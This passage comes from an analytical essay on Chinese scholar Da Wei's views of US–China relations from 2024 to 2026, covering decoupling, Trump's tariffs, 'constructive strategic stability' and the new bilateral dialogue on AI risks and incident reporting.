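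Da Wei has not answered Doshi by name in his main interviews of the period, but he has often answered Doshi's argument. He told The Trialogue that China does not aim to replace the American order and could not do so. In China-US Focus' *Diplomacy Starts with Education* (2024), he said China had probably gained more than any other country from the existing system since the Cold War, and the world should thank the United States for maintaining it. He said China wanted to contribute more and reform parts of the system, but Americans mistook this for an attempt to overturn all of it because they believed only liberal countries were entitled to reform a liberal order. He still held much the same view in a March 2026 interview with The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

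A sceptic could object that he says this to reassure foreigners. Godement, in *Negotiating Stability*, a 2025 introduction to one of Da Wei's interviews, recommends asking of any Chinese analyst whether he is writing for a foreign audience. In this case he told Chinese readers the same thing in the "new normal" essay, which makes it more likely that he means it. (He had also told them, ten months earlier, that staying connected was how to "win the long-term strategic game".)

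Da Wei's best argument about the government is that China has done well out of the current order, but this applies mainly to trade and investment. A country can value open markets and still want American forces and alliances out of its neighbourhood, and that second aim is a large part of what Doshi describes. Da Wei denies that China has this aim but gives no argument. His point about capability could also stop being true as China grows stronger.

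### Limited decoupling and the fence

Da Wei's next article appeared in the second issue of *International Economic Review* for 2024, though it is sometimes dated to 2023. His footnotes show that he was consulting sources in January 2024. In the article, he described three Americas. The first, Bill Clinton's, believed in free trade and welcomed China into it. The other two, "Trumpism" and "Sullivanism", had given up that belief. Sullivanism is named after Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who in April 2023 defended industrial policy at home and close economic cooperation with allies.

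Both schools saw China as part of what had gone wrong in the United States, so relations would stay poor under either. They disagreed about how much to rely on allies and experts and how far to decouple. Trump's advisers wanted to phase out all essential imports from China within four years, while Biden's officials said they wanted narrow restrictions and no general break. Da Wei preferred the Biden approach but complained that its supporters kept changing their definition of a strategic industry.

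This complaint helps explain what he told The Trialogue later that year. He said he had opposed any kind of decoupling two or three years earlier, but was now coming to accept some of it. Close interdependence had made both countries richer, but it had also cost jobs and left each side feeling exposed in political disputes. The pandemic had then convinced many people in the West that they could live without China. Both governments were now trying to build more complete economies at home. Da Wei did not think they would go back, and he hoped that a limited separation would let both feel safe. He still thought complete decoupling would be "a disaster for everyone". He did not accept even limited decoupling when it came to students, tourists and marriages, where he thought more was better.

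Slezkine, the host, compared the two countries to suburban neighbours who had to agree on the size of their yards and the height of the fence. (Biden's officials described their technology controls as a "small yard, high fence".) Da Wei replied that he did not much care about the size of the yard, as long as the fence stayed where it was. Companies and universities can work together on everything else if they know what is off limits. If the fence moves every month, they will stop cooperating even on what is still allowed, because it may soon be banned.

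The argument also addresses a worry he had raised that June, when he told China-US Focus that "de-risking" easily grows into decoupling, because a fixed boundary would stop that growth. But he had attributed the growth to lack of trust and the complexity of advanced technology, and a boundary removes neither. Technology changes, so a list of sensitive products soon goes out of date, and a government that distrusts the other will want to extend it. In the August 2025 interview that Godement introduced, he also discussed the scope of the controls. He accepted controls on technology with military uses but objected to those meant only to slow China's development, and he wanted the United States to lift some of them.

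### His forecasts for a second Trump term

Before the 2024 election, Da Wei told several interviewers that the choice of president would make a difference to China. Under Kamala Harris, he expected the uncomfortable coexistence to continue. If Trump won, he expected a big rise in tariffs, perhaps the 60 per cent Trump had promised, though he said it could be 30 or 100. He thought the two governments' 25 or so official dialogues would probably stop for the first six months of 2025, or even the whole year. That would interrupt working groups which, according to *Trump’s Return Scrambles Outlook* (Gupta, 2024), had met in earnest during 2024 and produced results. The Carter Center reported that Da Wei even thought relations could go into "freefall".

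He was right that tariffs would rise sharply, but they went outside even the very wide range he gave. The new American duties reached 145 per cent in April 2025, and a truce in May brought them down to 30 per cent. By his count they were still at 30 per cent in August, including 20 points imposed as a penalty over fentanyl. These came on top of tariffs from Trump's first term that Biden had kept and extended, so the total was above 30 per cent and closer to Trump's 60 per cent.

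Da Wei's forecast about dialogue was half right. He had said there would be no dialogue for a time, but senior officials were negotiating over trade within four months of the inauguration and had held several rounds of talks by late August. The regular meetings, though, seem to have been slower to return. In August, he was still hoping that a summit would set up frequent contact between the two countries' economic, foreign policy and military teams.

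Relations did not go into a lasting freefall. By then Da Wei was "cautiously optimistic" about a trade deal, and he thought that academic exchanges, though limited, were no worse than in 2024. His 2017 article was a better guide to what happened than his 2024 interviews. It described a president who makes an alarming threat and then bargains over withdrawing it, which is roughly what happened with the tariffs. It also suggested that Trump might agree to long-term strategic stability with China. In May 2026 Trump and Xi adopted almost exactly that phrase, as Da Wei noted in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026).

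## What does he argue now, and where does AI fit?

In August 2025, while Trump was raising tariffs on most of the world, Da Wei published *China Must Shoulder a Greater Historical Responsibility* in World Affairs, a magazine from a publishing house under China's foreign ministry. In the essay, he set out what China should do about an international order that the United States no longer wanted to lead.

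Da Wei described the post-war order as a blend of realism and liberalism. The realist part consists of sovereign states, equal in law, with the United Nations at the centre. In the liberal part, states give up some of their sovereignty to collective security and to common rules on trade and finance. He thought the West had promoted the liberal part because it expected the world to become Western, and had begun to dismantle it when China and the developing countries grew strong without becoming Western. China, with its memory of foreign domination, cares most about sovereignty. But it has also gained a lot from the liberal part, so he thought China should do more to look after it.

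He wanted China to keep the trading system going even if the United States dropped out, a situation he called "WTO minus 1". He also wanted the major powers to help end regional wars and to take up ideas such as a pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first. He feared that more countries would seek nuclear weapons as the United States stepped back from protecting its allies.

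Da was not proposing that China take America's place. In March 2026 he told The Paper that China had neither the wish nor the strength to fill the American "vacuum" alone. In June he told a Beijing seminar that America's "global institutional hegemony" was ending and would be hard to restore, because the world was rethinking the liberalism behind it. But *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?* (Yang, 2026) reports that he did not think American power itself was in decline. In his view, Washington now leads more through coercion and deals than through institutions.

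In the March interview, he acknowledged that China could not keep running trade surpluses as large as its 2025 surplus, which was the largest any country had ever run. He wanted China to rebalance its trade with its partners. In the August essay, he had presented China only as a defender of open trade.

### A "normal relationship"

At the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, Da Wei said in September 2025 that neither government had a strong incentive to improve relations, though both wanted to manage the risks, according to China-US Focus' *Stability Without Improvement*. He was more hopeful by 30 October, in the week Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship* (2025), an essay for the American journal Foreign Affairs, he argued that the two countries could move past hostility to a cool but peaceful coexistence.

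His main reason was that American policy had changed. He wrote that Trump's first term had set the United States against China, and Biden's had set the West against China. Trump's second term had set the United States against the rest of the world, so China was no longer the only target. Nationalists now led both countries, and he thought that an America preoccupied with its own affairs would show China more restraint, as it had that year in the South China Sea.

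He wanted the two economies to depend on each other more equally. For decades, China had relied on American finance and technology, and the United States on cheap Chinese goods. He thought large Chinese investments in American electric vehicles and batteries would help make this dependence more balanced, provided both governments agreed which sectors were open. He also asked the American military to patrol near China's coast less often and gather more of its intelligence by satellite. On Taiwan, he suggested that Washington formally oppose independence, and that Beijing hold fewer military exercises and increase exchanges across the strait.

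His 2022 essay on Taiwan had no proposals like these, which give each side something to do. The exchange is uneven, though, because a president who had formally opposed Taiwanese independence would find it hard to retract that position, while Beijing could resume its exercises within days. Da Wei also offered the Americans nothing for reducing their patrols except a lower risk of a clash.

### Why he thinks the balance will hold

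Da Wei told The Paper that stable relations had to rest on the strength of both countries, "especially China's own strength", rather than on American goodwill or luck. He reasoned that if China kept up its economic and technological progress, Americans would see that they could not gain overwhelming superiority and would have to accept coexistence.

In April 2026, he described the economic side of this to students at Peking University as "mutual assured disruption". The term is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in retaliation. According to Yenching Academy's *China-US Relations* (2026), a summary of his lecture and an interview before it, he said the United States had spent seven or eight years disrupting China's supply chains. China hit back effectively in 2025 with export controls on rare earths and other critical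 minerals. Da Wei thought each country could now hurt the other too much for either to rely on maximum pressure. He called this far from ideal but expected it to keep relations fairly stable for some years.

He counted five shocks to US–China relations since 2018: the first trade-war tariffs, the pandemic, the balloon incident of 2023, the tariffs of April 2025 and an extension of American export controls that September. Relations steadied after each one, under presidents of both parties, and he took this as evidence that both countries need stability whoever governs.

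This history is weaker support than it looks. Relations steadied but did not return to where they had been, and Da Wei himself told The Paper that Biden kept Trump's first tariffs and added to them. Three of the five shocks also came before China's 2025 mineral controls, so mutual disruption can hardly explain what happened after those three shocks.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed because a nuclear power cannot easily take away its rival's ability to retaliate, while a country that imports rare earths or chips can look for other suppliers or make its own. Da Wei wrote in Foreign Affairs that neither China nor the United States still accepts efficiency as a reason to depend on the other for critical goods and advanced technology. If both reduce that dependence, each will gradually lose leverage over the other. The investment he proposed would slow this process, but both governments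 would have to allow it despite their suspicion of each other.

He thinks leaders matter too. When a student asked whether the system or the decision-makers mattered more, he said the system makes war and complete decoupling unlikely even if the presidents seldom meet, while leaders determine how deep that stability is. He believes Trump has a fairly neutral view of China and will probably keep it. But he told The Paper that advisers, government departments and outside events limit what any president can do, and that policies often outlast the president who made them.

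### Constructive strategic stability

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Xi proposed that the two countries build a "constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability". Trump agreed and the White House confirmed it. The concept is supposed to guide relations for the next three years and beyond, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026).

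The two governments agreed on the phrase but described it rather differently. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, explained it as a positive stability based mainly on cooperation. *New vision for stable, constructive ties* (Zhao, 2026) reports that it also includes moderate competition and manageable differences. The White House added the condition that the relationship rest on "fairness and reciprocity", according to China-US Focus' *After Beijing, the Real Deal is Restraint*. Da Wei examined American demands for reciprocity in 2017 and saw in them a loss of confidence.

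Da Wei's own reading is more modest than Wang's. In his September 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, he described strategic stability as a new equilibrium in which the two countries can keep relations from getting worse, and can even cooperate more where their interests align. He made clear that he did not mean nuclear détente. (Nuclear strategists use "strategic stability" for a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first.)

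He had already written about the formula with Zhou Wuhua, a doctoral student at Tsinghua. Their 23-page paper, *Exploring Constructive Strategic Stability*, appeared in the May issue of CICIR's journal, Contemporary International Relations. Its subtitle calls the present an era of "dual-core multipolarity". CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026) is dated 22 May, only eight days after Xi made his proposal, so Da and Zhou had probably started work before the summit. CICIR had already used the phrase in an essay of 13 May, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

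CISS did not define "dual-core multipolarity" in its announcement. The Chinese term, 双核多极, literally means "two cores, many poles", which suggests a world where many powers act for themselves but China and the United States have the most influence. This seems to conflict with his August 2025 essay, in which he wrote that a move towards bipolarity would mean the failure of the multipolar vision. The two ideas are compatible if the cores do not gather the other powers into rival blocs, and he warned against such blocs in the same essay. He told the students at Peking University that middle powers such as Canada should find the position between China and the United States that suits them best, and avoid siding exclusively with either. But if Beijing and Washington settle the big questions between themselves, governments in Delhi or Brussels may see little difference between two cores and two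 poles.

### Are they just "empty words"?

Da Wei began the September essay by acknowledging that many observers in Washington had dismissed the formula as empty words. One critic, in ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)*, thought that Xi had needed to offer only "pageantry, purchases, and platitudes", with no concessions, and that people would soon forget the summit.

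He answered that the leaders of the two countries had not shared a definition of their relationship for more than a decade. He also argued that Beijing, which used to reject the American term "strategic competition", was now more confident about managing that competition, according to Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026). So the agreement was new, but that does not show that either government has behaved differently because of it. Morgan Stanley's former chief economist made a similar point in Semafor, noting that past summits had produced little of substance.

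Semafor also reported that the CIA's former head of China analysis suggested Beijing had probably approved the essay. Semafor gave no evidence for this, but if it is true, the essay was partly a message from China's leaders.

Da Wei accepted some of the criticism. In an interview with Phoenix Weekly as Xi arrived in Washington that month, he said this second summit needed to deepen the May formula and make it more specific. In 2015, he had wanted the two countries to agree on what kind of countries they should be. He now described the main task as "adjustment" (调适), which means finding new ways to get along while competition continues. The two countries would neither return to their old interdependence nor break apart completely, and would look for a new balance in each field.

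Some American analysts doubt that even this can last. Ryan Hass of Brookings argued in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* (2026) that China had not let its guard down in response to Trump's friendly gestures. Da Wei would probably agree, since he wants stability to rest on Chinese strength. The analyst Yun Sun raised a harder problem in Foreign Affairs in November. RealClearPolitics' *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente* (2026) summarises her as warning that a hawkish American backlash will follow Trump's presidency.

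That month, after the midterm elections, Da Wei told Yicai Global that most of the decoupling that was going to happen had already happened. He said the economic ties that had survived the past eight years would probably continue, because the mainstream American view is now that the two economies cannot and need not separate completely. He may be right about trade, but the next president could easily view China differently from Trump. According to The Paper, Da had said after a visit earlier in the year that Americans hold at least four or five different views of China, and that Trump's is one of the more favourable.

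### What he says about AI

In the same interview with Yicai Global, Da Wei said that AI had "already become the most important issue between China and the US". He said competition was particularly intense and expected it to become more so. From a certain perspective, he said, the rivalry was "almost a zero-sum game", which left little room for negotiation.

He then named two dangers that he thought the countries had a common interest in preventing: AI becoming uncontrollable, and malicious use by companies, terrorist organisations or individuals, who might invade people's privacy or make illicit profits. He expected future negotiations on AI governance to focus increasingly on these concerns.

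This is consistent if the rivalry is about who leads. Only one of the two countries can be ahead, but an AI system that nobody can control, or one used by terrorists, could harm them both, whichever of them built it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline for much the same reason while they raced to build missiles.

In practice, the two are harder to separate because both involve the same models. A company that delays a model to test it may lose ground to its rivals. A government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its country's models can do. The closer the race is to zero-sum, the more a country loses by taking these steps first. Da Wei did not say how the two governments could be persuaded to accept that loss.

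He also did not discuss what governments themselves might do with AI. Beijing and Washington can easily agree to oppose terrorists and fraudsters, but would find it much harder to agree about their own cyber operations or weapons. He did not say how either country could verify the other's promises, what technical limits they might put on models, or what would count as losing control. These gaps are not surprising in a short answer from a general interview.

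His other recent remarks on AI are brief. He listed the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as one of three moments in 2025 that made China more confident. He also told the students at Peking University that international relations specialists now need some training in science and technology as well as the humanities.

Two of his CISS colleagues have been more specific, as AI Safety in China reported in May. Xiao Qian argued that talk of an "AI race" is harmful because it feeds mistrust and weakens the incentives for safety. Her position is quite different from Da Wei's "almost zero-sum" view. But she thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow cooperation where the risks are clearly shared, such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear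 weapons to other nuclear powers and work out more detailed controls with the United States.

AI may matter more to Da Wei's theory of stability than he has said. He thinks coexistence will last as long as neither country can hope for overwhelming superiority, and he has pointed to China's technological breakthroughs as evidence that export controls have not given the United States that superiority. But if AI is nearly zero-sum and as important as he says, one country might pull far ahead in it. That country would then have less reason to accept coexistence, a possibility he did not discuss with Yicai Global.

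### The official talks

The two governments' own talks are a rough test of his expectation. At the May summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which would be the two countries' first formal discussion of its risks since May 2024. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

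It took about four months. In mid-September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). On 20 September, officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place during that round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

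The Washington summit ended a few days later without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments announced that they would continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

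Bessent later told members of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the talks were meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported on 11 November. The subjects fit Da Wei's expectation well, but he spoke weeks after the governments had announced their plans, so he was partly describing what they were already doing. The September talks also took place within trade consultations, where disputes over tariffs or chips could easily delay the talks.

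As of the 17th, the November round had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body for such questions, modelled partly on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, exchange information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. Their plan covers much of what Da Wei left open, but it does not cover limits on the models themselves.
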